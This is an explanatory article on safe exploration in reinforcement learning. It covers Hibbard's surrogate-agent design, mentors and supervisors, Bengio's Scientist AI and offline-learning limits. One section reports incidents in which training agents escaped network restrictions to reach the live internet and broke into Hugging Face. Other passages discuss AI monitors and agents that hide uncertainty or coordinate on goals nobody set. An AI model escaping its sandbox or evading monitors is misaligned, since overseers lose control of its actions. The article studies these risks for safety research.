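# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning through surrogate agents, supervisors and mentors

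## Why would a learning system need someone else to act for it?

Safe exploration is a research problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The program must try actions whose effects it does not yet know, and some actions do irreparable damage. In some remedies, a person or a trusted program acts in the learner's place, and the learner studies the record. Bill Hibbard proposed a strict version in 2012, in which human-level surrogate agents take all the actions and the learner may only observe. Other researchers have had human supervisors oversee learners in experiments, or proved theorems about learners that ask a mentor for help.

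### Learning by trial and error

At each step, a reinforcement learner is in some state, which for a drone might be its height, speed and battery charge. It takes an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The learner chooses actions using its policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward over time. The record of actions and observations is called the interaction history. Without other help, the learner has only this history to learn from, because nobody tells it which action would have been right.

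A learner that always took the action with the best record so far might never discover a better one. Designers therefore make it explore, which means taking some actions to learn their effects. In the simplest method, epsilon-greedy exploration, the learner picks a random action in a small fraction of steps. Researchers use regret to measure how much less reward the learner earns than a reference policy, such as the best possible one. If the average regret per step shrinks to zero, the learner's average reward approaches that of the reference policy.

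In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out that much of the field studies only "ergodic" environments, in which a suitable policy can lead from any state to any other. Such environments have no traps, situations from which no action leads back to good outcomes, so the learner can recover from every mistake. A video game that restarts after each loss is close to ergodic, but flying a helicopter is not, because a crash may be irreversible.

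Suppose a learner has ten actions at every step, one of them fatal. It has already found a good action and takes it 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time it picks one of the ten at random, so its chance of taking the fatal one is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%, per step. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. The learner can't learn from experience to avoid the fatal action, because it dies the first time it takes it. If it explored a tenth as often, it would have about the same chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

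Exploring less over time gives the learner only limited protection. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, it has about a 47% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 24% chance of surviving a million, and the chance keeps falling towards zero. With probability 1/t², its chance of surviving indefinitely is about 84%, but it makes fewer than two exploratory picks on average in its whole existence, too few to learn much about which of the ten actions is best.

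### Heaven or Hell

Even a learner that explores more cleverly than by picking actions at random cannot always work out beforehand which ones are dangerous. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and its history gives it no way to tell which is which. Trying either action could trap it in low reward, but avoiding an untried action could mean missing the high reward.

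No algorithm can avoid this problem. Suppose an algorithm picks the first of two actions with probability p. It succeeds with probability p in a world where that action leads to Heaven, and with probability 1 − p in the mirror-image world. These probabilities cannot both exceed one half. If the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, then in at least one of the two worlds the expected regret over T steps is at least T/2, so the average regret per step stays at least 1/2 however long the learner runs. More computing power doesn't help, because the only decision that matters comes before any evidence.

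Any positive result therefore needs an additional assumption, and Plaut and colleagues sort earlier work by the assumption it makes. Most authors assume that the learner can recover from every error, for instance because someone periodically resets it. Some give it prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a fully safe policy. A few let it ask for help. A less obvious way to assume away the danger is to compare the learner only with what was still possible from the state it has reached. By that standard, a learner that has entered Hell performs perfectly, since every action there is equally bad.

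A mentor who knows the right action removes the difficulty, because the learner can ask, see which action the mentor takes, and never have to try the other. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the difference in expected total reward between the learner and the mentor when both start from the same state. This makes the goal attainable, but it also means that a learner who follows a mentor into Hell has no regret.

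### Why an optimal learner must try everything

In Heaven or Hell, the outcome depends on one choice that the learner must make without evidence. A learner with a long life in a dangerous world can gather evidence first and need only do well eventually, but Cohen and colleagues proved that these advantages are not enough under a standard definition of doing well eventually.

The value of a policy after an interaction history h is the reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V^π(h) for the value of the learner's policy and V*(h) for the best value attainable from that point. The learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V*(h) − V^π(h) goes to zero, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This is a very hard standard to meet across so many environments,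 although it doesn't count past mistakes against the learner. Even a learner in Hell can do well, because it is compared only with the best it could still achieve from there.

The theorem applies to any event, such as the destruction of the learner. If the learner is strongly asymptotically optimal and the true environment contains no "heaven", then with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "No heaven" means that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1, which would amount to near-maximal reward forever. An event stays accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable plan of k steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. A learner for which destruction has become inaccessible counts as "incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues admit that the word does not suit a chess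 program, which never could destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof rests on a "Try Everything" lemma: the learner carries out every computable plan, from every recurring situation, infinitely often. Suppose it gave up on some plan after n tries. A second computable environment matches the true one exactly until the next try and pays maximal reward forever after it. The learner's observations fit both environments equally well, so it would not make that try in the second environment either. It would miss the reward and so not be optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. (The no-heaven condition matters here because a learner that already collected near-maximal reward would lose nothing by ignoring the second environment's reward.) One of the plans the learner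 must keep trying is the fatal one. The learner survives each execution of it with probability at most 1 − ε, and therefore survives n executions with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for learners whose gap approaches zero only on average over time. It covers dangers that have occasion to arise with a positive frequency.

How much this should worry a designer depends on whether the agent must be prepared for "every environment". The lemma relies on environments in which some apparently pointless act fails a thousand times and then brings a great reward on the next attempt. The theorem doesn't apply if the designer can rule out such environments in advance, and Cohen and colleagues claim it only for agents that cannot exclude any computable environment beforehand. The theorem also gives no time by which the agent will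 be destroyed. Destruction is certain only in the limit, which may lie beyond the working life of any machine.

A learner can also avoid this danger by giving up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. AIXI, an idealised learner that weighs all computable environments by their prior plausibility and maximises expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a small example with a learner of this type. A safe action always pays 1/2. A second action has a prior probability of one half of never paying; otherwise, it pays nothing before some unknown step and 1 from then on. At the start, trying the second action once has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the learner tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the learner sticks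 to the safe action.

Stopping seems reasonable there, but the learner's safety now depends on its prior beliefs. If these leave out the possibility that the second action is fatal, the learner's initial calculation will lead it to take that action. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose having a mentor explore for the learner, and they promise only that the learner will eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

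### Surrogates, supervisors and mentors

Someone else can act for the learner in three ways, which differ in when the stand-in takes control. If a drone is learning to fly among buildings, a surrogate, either a human pilot or another program, flies throughout data collection, and the learner only receives the record. A supervisor watches the learner fly and replaces any command that looks dangerous. A mentor takes over when the learner defers or a fixed rule triggers a handover, perhaps because the scene is unlike anything in the learner's history.

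Supervisors, mentors and surrogates differ in who must recognise danger. A supervisor has to spot a bad action before it takes effect. Cohen and colleagues prefer this approach when the human is capable of it, because it interferes least with an otherwise successful learner, but they doubt that humans often are. A person may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may still fail to see the danger when a machine begins it. A mentor needs only to act safely, which is easier, but then the learner (or the rule) has to notice when the learner doesn't know enough to act safely. With surrogates, the learner doesn't have to make this judgement during data collection, but the surrogates must take all the actions, and the learner sees the effects only of those they chose.

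Benjamin Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, compares constant supervision with supervision on request. He argues that human supervisors become impractical as the number of deployed systems grows, and that a person may react too slowly to verify each action before the system takes it. An AI supervisor can misjudge an unfamiliar situation just as the supervised system can. Plaut prefers agents that recognise their own uncertainty, ask for help, and act cautiously until it arrives. He grants that an agent with aims of its own would probably conceal its uncertainty and not ask, but he intends the method to shape what the agent wants during training, not to catch a hostile agent after deployment.

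A learner may also need to take more exploratory actions than humans have time to check, so it would have to sort the risky ones from the harmless ones itself. If the designer has a trusted policy and a model of the environment, they can automate some of the checking by letting the learner take any action from which the trusted policy could still recover. For example, the drone may dive as long as the trusted policy can pull it out in time.

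Two related remedies need no stand-in. In simulation, the learner acts for itself in a copy of the world where its mistakes do no damage, but what it learns is only as accurate as the copy. Hand-written safety rules override the learner in situations the designers foresaw, such as by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they don't protect against failures nobody foresaw.

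### The training pause of September 2026

AI companies now use reinforcement learning to train agents that search, run code and operate software. On 20 September 2026, an agent training on a search task at OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the outside network and used it to question a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report on the incident. OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the run was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools.

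Asking a chatbot some questions is not a catastrophe, but two details in the report are relevant to exploration. First, OpenAI says the reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour", but a penalty reaches the learner only after the act, which is too late if the act cannot be undone. Second, the human check also came late. Business Standard reports that the run failed to stop automatically and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A supervisor in the sense used here would have had to block the attempt itself.

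This was the second interruption within months. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). By 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

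OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and the company fixed the flaws. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also reported weaknesses they had found in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

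OpenAI has since addressed the problem with a form of simulation. Its agents train in an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. On 18 November the company reaffirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. The learner still takes all its own actions. OpenAI intends many of these models for agents that browse and use apps for customers, so they will use the live web after training. There, the company expects to depend more on the models' alignment and on system-level controls.

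## How was the surrogate-agent design meant to work, and what does its proof show?

Hibbard proposed surrogate agents as part of a plan for AI far more capable than people. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) addresses a danger that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had described. An AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources, since both help it reach the goal. In Bostrom's example, an AI that exists only to compute pi may destroy humanity to remove threats and gain computing power. Hibbard wanted to give the AI a goal drawn from human values, so that harming people would conflict with that goal.

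People cannot write their values down accurately. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book that extends the paper, Hibbard (2015) describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard compared the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs built on linguists' rules. He expected programs to be able to learn human values from observation in a similar way.

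Learning everyone's values takes a powerful learner, but a powerful learner is safe only if it already has those values. Hibbard proposed to avoid this dilemma by dividing the work between two agents. The learning agent observes the world and builds an environment model, a program that predicts observations from actions and includes models of people and what they value. The acting agent later uses this model to decide what to do.

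The learner must observe actions to learn to predict their effects, but Hibbard thought it too dangerous to let it act, so surrogates act for it. They communicate with people through words and images, while the learner observes these conversations, people's interactions with each other, and physical objects. After a period set by the designers, the learner reports its model. The acting agent then works without surrogates.

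### How the learner chooses its model

The learner compares programs that might have produced its interaction history h. For each program q, it multiplies two numbers. P(h|q) is the probability that q would produce the recorded observations in response to the recorded actions. The other number is the prior, the weight that the program gets before any evidence, which is 4^(−|q|) for a program |q| bits long. The learner reports the program with the highest product:

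λ(h) = argmax_q P(h|q) × 4^(−|q|)

By Bayes' theorem, this is the most probable program given the history. The prior favours simple explanations, because each extra bit divides a program's score by four. Hibbard used 4 rather than 2 so that the weights, summed over all lengths, would not exceed 1. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so a weight of 4^(−n) for each gives them 2^(−n) in total.

Hibbard's example is a three-step history with actions a, a, b and observations 1, 0, 1. One program ignores the actions and produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A lookup table that lists the three observations gives the history a probability of 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the program takes 10 bits and the table 14. Their scores are then 0.128 × 4^(−10) and 1 × 4^(−14). The program's score is about 33 times the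 table's (0.128 × 4^4), even though the table fits the history perfectly.

In the book, Hibbard changed the prior to 2^(−|q|), which is possible if no program is the beginning of another. The program's lead then falls to 0.128 × 2^4, or about 2. More data would increase the lead under either prior. If the next ten observations were eight 1s and two 0s, and the table grew by one bit per observation, the program would lead by a factor of about 230,000 under the old prior and 14 under the new one.

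The learner can also find the best program in a finite time, because every finite history has a lookup table that fits it perfectly. If the table has n bits, any longer program scores lower, however well it fits, so the learner need only check programs of up to n bits. In the example there are 32,766 of them. The number roughly doubles with each extra bit, so a table of a thousand bits would require a search through more than 10^300 programs. Hibbard calls the procedure impractical and offers it as a theoretical framework.

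A short history can also favour a misleading program. The book adds a program with two internal states, whose observations depend on the actions. It gives the three-step history a probability of 0.224, which is 1.75 times 0.128. But each extra bit of length divides a program's prior weight by 2 under the new prior and by 4 under the old one, so if the two-state program is even one bit longer, the learner will report a world in which actions make no difference.

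A longer history does not always lead to the true program either. Hibbard points out that the world may pass through early situations that never recur, so an unlucky start can permanently favour the wrong program. He does obtain a positive result for worlds that, under random actions, always settle into the same set of situations, each reachable from the others. If the learner considers only programs that describe such worlds, its model and the true program come to behave very similarly. The Heaven or Hell problem does not meet this condition, because the learner can end up in either of two places and cannot move between them. The calculation also gives equal weight to every sequence of actions, including those that a careful surrogate would never take.

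### The surrogates in 2012 and in the book

The 2012 paper calls for many "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" that are independent of the learner and of each other. Hibbard did not say how to build them, how to check that they are safe, or why they must be independent.

According to Hibbard's book, the surrogates are kept separate so that none of them can form a model of human society. Each communicates with only one person and never with another surrogate. Hibbard illustrates the danger with a fictional company, Omniscience, whose central server talks to all its customers through their electronic companions. The server learns who influences whom, and the chief executive tells it to maximise profits. It could then steer public opinion and politics in ways that nobody at the company understands, which a surrogate that communicates with only one person could not do.

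This restriction limits the scale of the harm, but a surrogate could still deceive the one person it talks to. The reasoning also depends on the surrogate learning about society only through its own conversations. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so a surrogate built from such a model would have learned a great deal about society before its first conversation.

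Hibbard did not settle on the one-person version. In a later chapter of the book, on testing AI, he describes the 2012 surrogates again, almost word for word. That chapter develops a companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, which uses the same learner and surrogates but turns the finished model into a simulated world. Designers run a proposed AI inside it and look at the futures the AI would bring about. They look only after the simulation has ended, because otherwise the AI could offer to serve them in the real world in return for favours in the simulated one. Hibbard did not claim to have resolved every such risk, and he thought the greatest was that the users themselves would be tempted to let the AI act in the real world on their behalf.

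The book also lets people refuse a surrogate, in which case the learner still observes them but may model their values less accurately. They can also refuse to be modelled at all, but then only other people's compassion protects their interests. Hibbard adds a training period for the acting agent, after the surrogates' work and before the agent chooses its actions freely. In this period, designers force it to undergo damage and upgrades so that it learns how these affect its ability to reach its goals. It could not easily learn this from the surrogates' record, because the surrogates are different machines.

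### What the acting agent does with the model

To judge a possible future, the acting agent queries the model of each person, which outputs a rating from 0 to 1. The model is probabilistic, so the agent averages over the possible ratings. It then combines everyone's ratings with a formula that gives more weight to raising a low rating than to raising a high one by the same amount.

The agent's score depends on how people, as they were when the learner finished its model, would rate the future. If it used their future opinions, the agent could improve its score by changing people until they liked whatever it did. So the model of a present-day person explores a simulation of the future and rates it. The list of people is also fixed, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

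Values fixed in this way go out of date. In 2012 Hibbard saw risks both in updating them and in leaving them alone, but by 2015 he had decided that a world run on obsolete values was the greater risk. So he designed the agent to update its goal as people changed, and added a condition that gives no credit for actions that raise the score by altering people's values.

Hibbard offered no proof that the acting agent would avoid all unintended behaviour. He acknowledged that imagining a future is different from living in it, and that human values don't satisfy the mathematical conditions for a utility function. Even so, he argued that the agent would not cause human extinction as a side effect of some other aim, because every sane person would give extinction almost the lowest possible rating. That conclusion depends on the learner's model correctly predicting both the outcome and people's ratings.

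Hibbard became more doubtful as the design grew. The book lists eight mechanisms in the design, and he warns that such a complex proposal is likely to contain errors. He saw little prospect of proving that it would behave ethically and suggested estimating the probability of failure instead. He also considered the technical problems less dangerous than the use of advanced AI in military and economic competition.

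### The proof

Hibbard's safety proof covers only the learner. It is meant to show that the learner reports its chosen model accurately and does nothing its designers did not intend.

An ordinary agent in Hibbard's framework predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one with the best expected outcome. The learner does neither. One can still think of it as having the goal of finding the program with the highest product of fit and prior, and a single action, reporting that program. But the product depends only on the program and the history, which ends before the learner compares any programs. The learner gains nothing by misreporting, because its report can't change the product for any program.

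The history may contain enough information for the learner to work out what people intend to do with the model. Hibbard answers that the learner makes no predictions about its report, so it cannot choose the report for its effects. He concedes that the result may seem obvious, but thinks it worth proving because unintended behaviour can be subtle.

The proof does rule out one important kind of failure, in which the learner has a reason to mislead its designers. If the designers rewarded the learner whenever they liked its report, it could get more reward for a flattering model than for an accurate one. Under Hibbard's rule, their reaction comes too late to affect the learner's reward.

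Here, however, "accurately" means only that the learner reports the program with the highest score, which may still be wrong about the world. If the surrogates' actions reveal too little, the learner will report a bad model, and the acting agent will rely on it.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the history is complete before the learner reports, which is true if the learner reports only once. If it keeps observing and reports again, the new history includes people's reactions to the earlier report, so the learner has influenced its own data. The designers must also decide what the learner observes and for how long, because a learner that could point its own cameras would be choosing actions.

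It is also easier to assume that the learner makes no predictions about its report than to build such a learner. The model predicts human behaviour and may predict how people will respond to the model itself. Hibbard's formula does not use these predictions to decide what to report, but engineers would have to show that the actual machine does not use them that way either.

This is hard because no machine could complete the full search for a history of realistic length. A practical learner would examine some of the programs and report the best it had found. More computing power would then improve its result, whereas the learner in the proof doesn't need more. A simple search procedure still could not seek extra computers, because it only compares programs. But if engineers trained a large neural network to find good models, they would not know exactly what computation the training had produced.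 The network could do well on past data and still choose some of its reports for a reason other than finding a good model. Hibbard's proof doesn't address this possibility.

Hibbard knew he would need approximations. He suggested building known physics, biology and economics into the language the learner writes its programs in, so the search would reach plausible models sooner. He also proposed delaying the acting agent until the estimated errors fell below a set threshold. Both measures could make the model more accurate, but neither would show that an approximate learner reports honestly.

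In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, Luke Muehlhauser raised a more general objection from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who had compared proposals of this kind to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Hibbard replied that early engineers could have foreseen that cars would carry people at speed and hold concentrated fuel, and that some dangers of AI were just as foreseeable. This is a fair defence of studying the dangers early, but it gives less support to a particular safety proof, which depends on details of the machine that nobody yet knew.

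The proof also assumes that safe, human-level surrogates exist. Surrogates ease the original dilemma, because a surrogate needs less ability than the learner and does not have to understand everyone's values. But someone must first build AI agents that can talk with people at a human level and be trusted to do so unsupervised. Those agents need at least some grasp of what people value, and they cannot get it from a learner that depends on them for its data. People could serve as surrogates instead, but the one-person version would then need about as many surrogates as there are people to model.

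Incidents like those at OpenAI give little reason to assume that surrogates are safe. Bengio notes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that agents have even worked together towards goals nobody had given them.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system that closely resembles Hibbard's learner. This "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part, the world model, would develop causal theories to explain the data, and another would use these theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no lasting goals, and its only "actions" would be its answers.

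Like Hibbard, Bengio separates understanding the world from having preferences about it. Hibbard's learner keeps only the most probable program, but *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio's world model is Bayesian, so it can keep several theories and weigh them by their probability. This difference matters when evidence is thin. Under the book's prior, if the only candidates for the three-step history were the 10-bit program and the lookup table, the table would have about a one-in-three chance of being right, and Hibbard's learner would discard it. Suppose two theories about a new drug had the same odds, and only the less likely one predicted that the drug was lethal. Hibbard's learner would predict no danger, while a system that weighed both theories would estimate the risk at about one in three. Hibbard mentions that all programs could be summed in this way, and notes that a computer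 could approximate the sum to any precision.

The two proposals also differ in their sources of data. Scientist AI needs no surrogates because it can learn from what people have already written. Much of this writing describes people's actions and the consequences, including accidents and crimes that no safe surrogate would repeat. In effect, the writers and the people they described were unknowing stand-ins. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio also intends to use open-source AI models in training the system.

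Written records contain lies and mistakes as well as facts, and they reflect their writers' goals. In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, announced a paper on this problem, "Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor". According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), today's AI systems may acquire unwanted goals by imitating people or seeking users' approval. LawZero therefore trains its system to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". The system can then try to explain a false statement without accepting it as true or imitating the person who wrote it.

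LawZero's safety argument also rests on an idea close to Hibbard's. Training rewards the system for how well its theories explain the data and never for the consequences of its answers, which LawZero calls consequence invariance. Hibbard achieved something similar by ending the history before the report. LawZero also considers what training might actually produce, which Hibbard's proof leaves out. It argues that a system could do serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and that nothing in the training encourages this. It concludes that, under stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small.

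The practical value of this mathematical argument depends on whether real training meets those conditions. Bengio and colleagues discuss how Scientist AI might become an agent, either because someone modifies it or because agency emerges unintentionally. The complete system will also do more than answer questions. LawZero plans to have separate, auditable code carry out searches and use tools, with a guardrail that withholds answers rated too risky. Hibbard's learner reports only once, but Scientist AI would answer many questions over time, so people's responses to its answers could enter its later data.

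Bengio also wants Scientist AI to supervise other AI agents by checking their actions. He hopes to build a safe observer first and use it to keep agents safe, whereas Hibbard needed safe agents before he could train a safe observer. Bengio told reporters that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agents it monitors, and that matching the scale of today's leading systems would take support from donors, governments or AI companies.

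Some of that support has arrived. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* that Canada has since committed 150 million Canadian dollars to the project and Germany 100 million euros. In November 2026, Be Giant still described Scientist AI as a system researchers were building.

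## What can a learner find out from actions it did not take?

Hibbard's learner has to work out the effects of future actions from a record of what its surrogates did. Researchers call this off-policy learning, because the learner studies one policy using data that another policy produced. If the learner cannot add to the record, they call it offline learning. Engineers use offline learning when trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as in robotics and healthcare.

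### Coverage

Suppose surrogates take a particular action in 1% of their visits to a situation. A learner that needs 100 trials of the action, enough to estimate its success rate to within about ten percentage points, must wait for about 10,000 visits. If the surrogates never take the action, the learner will never see it tried. Plans of several steps need even more data. The surrogates will carry out a plan of three such actions in a row about once in a million attempts, so 100 trials will take about 100 million attempts.

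Coverage is the extent to which the record includes the actions whose effects the learner needs to know. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it with a ratio in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021). For a state s and an action a, d^π(s,a) is how often the new policy π would be in s and take a, as a share of all its steps. The same share in the recorded data is μ(s,a). The coefficient C^π is the smallest number for which

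d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C^π for every state s and action a

If the new policy visits the situation as often as the surrogates did but always takes an action they took 1% of the time, the ratio there is 1/0.01 = 100. If the surrogates never took that action, the ratio is infinite. If they already followed the new policy, the ratio is 1 everywhere.

The learner needs data in proportion to this coefficient. For a world with |S| states and tasks of H steps, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the number of samples as roughly |S|H²C*/ε², ignoring constant factors, where C* is the coefficient of the best possible policy and ε is the shortfall in reward that the designer will accept. A learner whose surrogates have a C* of 100 therefore needs 100 times as much data as one whose surrogates act optimally. According to the survey, if C* is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee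 to do better than the recorded policy. This limit describes the worst case, and if the surrogates sometimes took a good action and sometimes a bad one, the learner can still beat them by always taking the good one.

Designers cannot calculate C* exactly, because it depends on the best policy, which they don't know. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they can only estimate C* from the data. An offline learner also cannot improve its coverage, because it cannot collect new data.

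### Caution about untried actions

Safe surrogates can't provide complete coverage, since they avoid dangerous actions such as driving off a cliff. The learner may not need complete coverage, because the record has to cover only what a good policy does, as *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. A good policy avoids those dangerous actions too. But the learner still needs some reason to avoid actions it knows nothing about.

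A learner that simply takes the action with the highest predicted value can be misled by errors in its predictions for untried actions. Suppose it has one well-tested action worth 0.6 and 100 untried actions worth 0.5 each, and its predictions for the untried ones have random errors of about 0.1. The highest of those 100 predictions will be about 0.75 on average, so the learner will usually abandon the better action for a worse one. It would soon discover the mistake if it could try the action, but it can't do that when learning offline.

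The usual remedy is pessimism, which *A Tutorial* (2025) describes as a penalty on the value of actions that the data cover poorly. Suppose one action succeeded in 240 of 400 trials and another in 4 of 4. With a penalty of 1/√n for n trials, the first scores 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 and the second 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the learner chooses the well-tested action.

A pessimistic learner avoids untried actions that are deadly, but also ones that are harmless. The surrogates may have left an action untried because it was deadly or because they never thought of it, and the record of actions and results is the same in both cases.

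Knowledge of how the world works can fill some of these gaps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves that a learner that weighs possible environment models by their probability can manage with weaker coverage than one that must guard against the worst of those models. If every plausible model predicts that a dropped glass will break, the learner doesn't need to see anyone drop it. The prediction can still be wrong if the true model is not among those the learner considers.

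### Hidden information

Even with good coverage, a learner can draw a false conclusion if the surrogates knew something it does not. Suppose a surrogate doctor sees 1,000 patients, half of them robust and half frail. The doctor can tell them apart and gives a new drug only to the robust ones. Robust patients recover 90% of the time and frail ones 30%, with or without the drug. So 450 of the 500 treated patients recover, but only 150 of the 500 untreated ones, and a learner that cannot tell the two groups apart could wrongly conclude that the drug works.

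A learner that sees only whether each patient took the drug and recovered will conclude that the drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 90%, even though the drug has no effect. If the learner then treats everyone, 60% will recover, the same as if it had treated nobody. Half the patients took the drug, and the ratio for a policy of treating everyone is only 2, so poor coverage does not explain the mistake. Data from more patients would only make the learner more confident in it.

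Recording what the doctor saw would show the learner that every robust patient took the drug and no frail patient did. The learner still could not compare treated and untreated patients of the same kind unless the doctor decided some cases by tossing a coin. If the doctor did this for 100 patients, half of them robust, about 30 of the 50 treated and 30 of the 50 untreated would recover. But the doctor would then have to give an unproven drug to frail patients, which the doctor may have been trying to avoid.

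Another error can appear once the learner starts to act by imitating an expert. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A program trained on the expert's record correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the program has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and becomes certain of a prize, although its real chance is one half.

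Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They distinguish it from mistakes like the one about the drug, which are already present when the learner studies the record. Both problems arise because the person or program that acted had information the learner lacks.

A learner avoids the delusion if it learns from the results of its actions but never treats its choice of action as evidence. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with five slot-machine arms, one paying out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A deluded imitator starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. After picking one at random, it raises that arm's chance to 60% before seeing any result. If the arm then pays nothing, the imitator lowers the chance only to 33%, when it should be about 8%. In three sample runs of twenty rounds,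 the deluded imitator settled mainly on a wrong arm in two, while a corrected version found the best arm in all three.

To train the corrected version, Ortega and colleagues need an expert who knows the hidden facts and can say what it would do in situations the learner has got into. If the expert is gone and only the record remains, they consider the problem unsolved. Even a record of every possible sequence of events would not be enough, because the learner also needs some assumption about what the expert knew, or observations rich enough to reveal it. Designers who use surrogates should therefore record what the surrogates see as well as what they do, which is easier with a program than with a person.

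### Learning from another learner's games

Passive learning can fail even when the learner sees everything the actor sees. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) adapted a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled their movement, and only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

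Ostrovski and colleagues trained two programs to play Atari video games. Each used a neural network to estimate the value of every action. The active learner played the games, usually taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. The passive learner trained on the same batches of the active learner's experience, in the same order. The programs had the same design and differed only in their networks' random starting weights. Training lasted 200 million steps in each of 57 games, and the researchers regularly had both programs play to compare their scores.

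The passive learner generally failed to learn from data that were sufficient for the active learner. After 100 million steps, the two learners preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, averaged over the games. Their value estimates tended to be similar for actions the active learner usually took and to differ for other actions. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive learner greatly overvalued some actions, and these errors grew as training continued.

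In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained one program, copied it and froze the original. The copy then continued learning passively, from games the original played. It started with the same skill as the original, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The researchers first suspected bootstrapping, in which a program bases its estimate for one step partly on its own estimate for the next, so errors can spread. They had the passive learner use the active learner's estimates instead of its own. It stopped overvaluing actions but still played badly in most of the games they examined, so bootstrapping made the problem worse but was not the main cause.

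The passive learner came closer to the active learner's performance when the active learner took more random actions, because the data then covered a wider range of actions. Making the game itself more random had little effect, since this added no new actions to the data. Training the passive learner longer on the same data made it perform worse.

The use of neural networks also contributed to the passive learner's poorer performance. A neural network does not store a separate value for every action in every state, but generalises from common cases to rare ones, and can do so wrongly. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive learner did as well as its partner when it used the partner's network for all but the last layer and trained only that layer. It had less opportunity to generalise badly because it trained less of the network on its partner's data.

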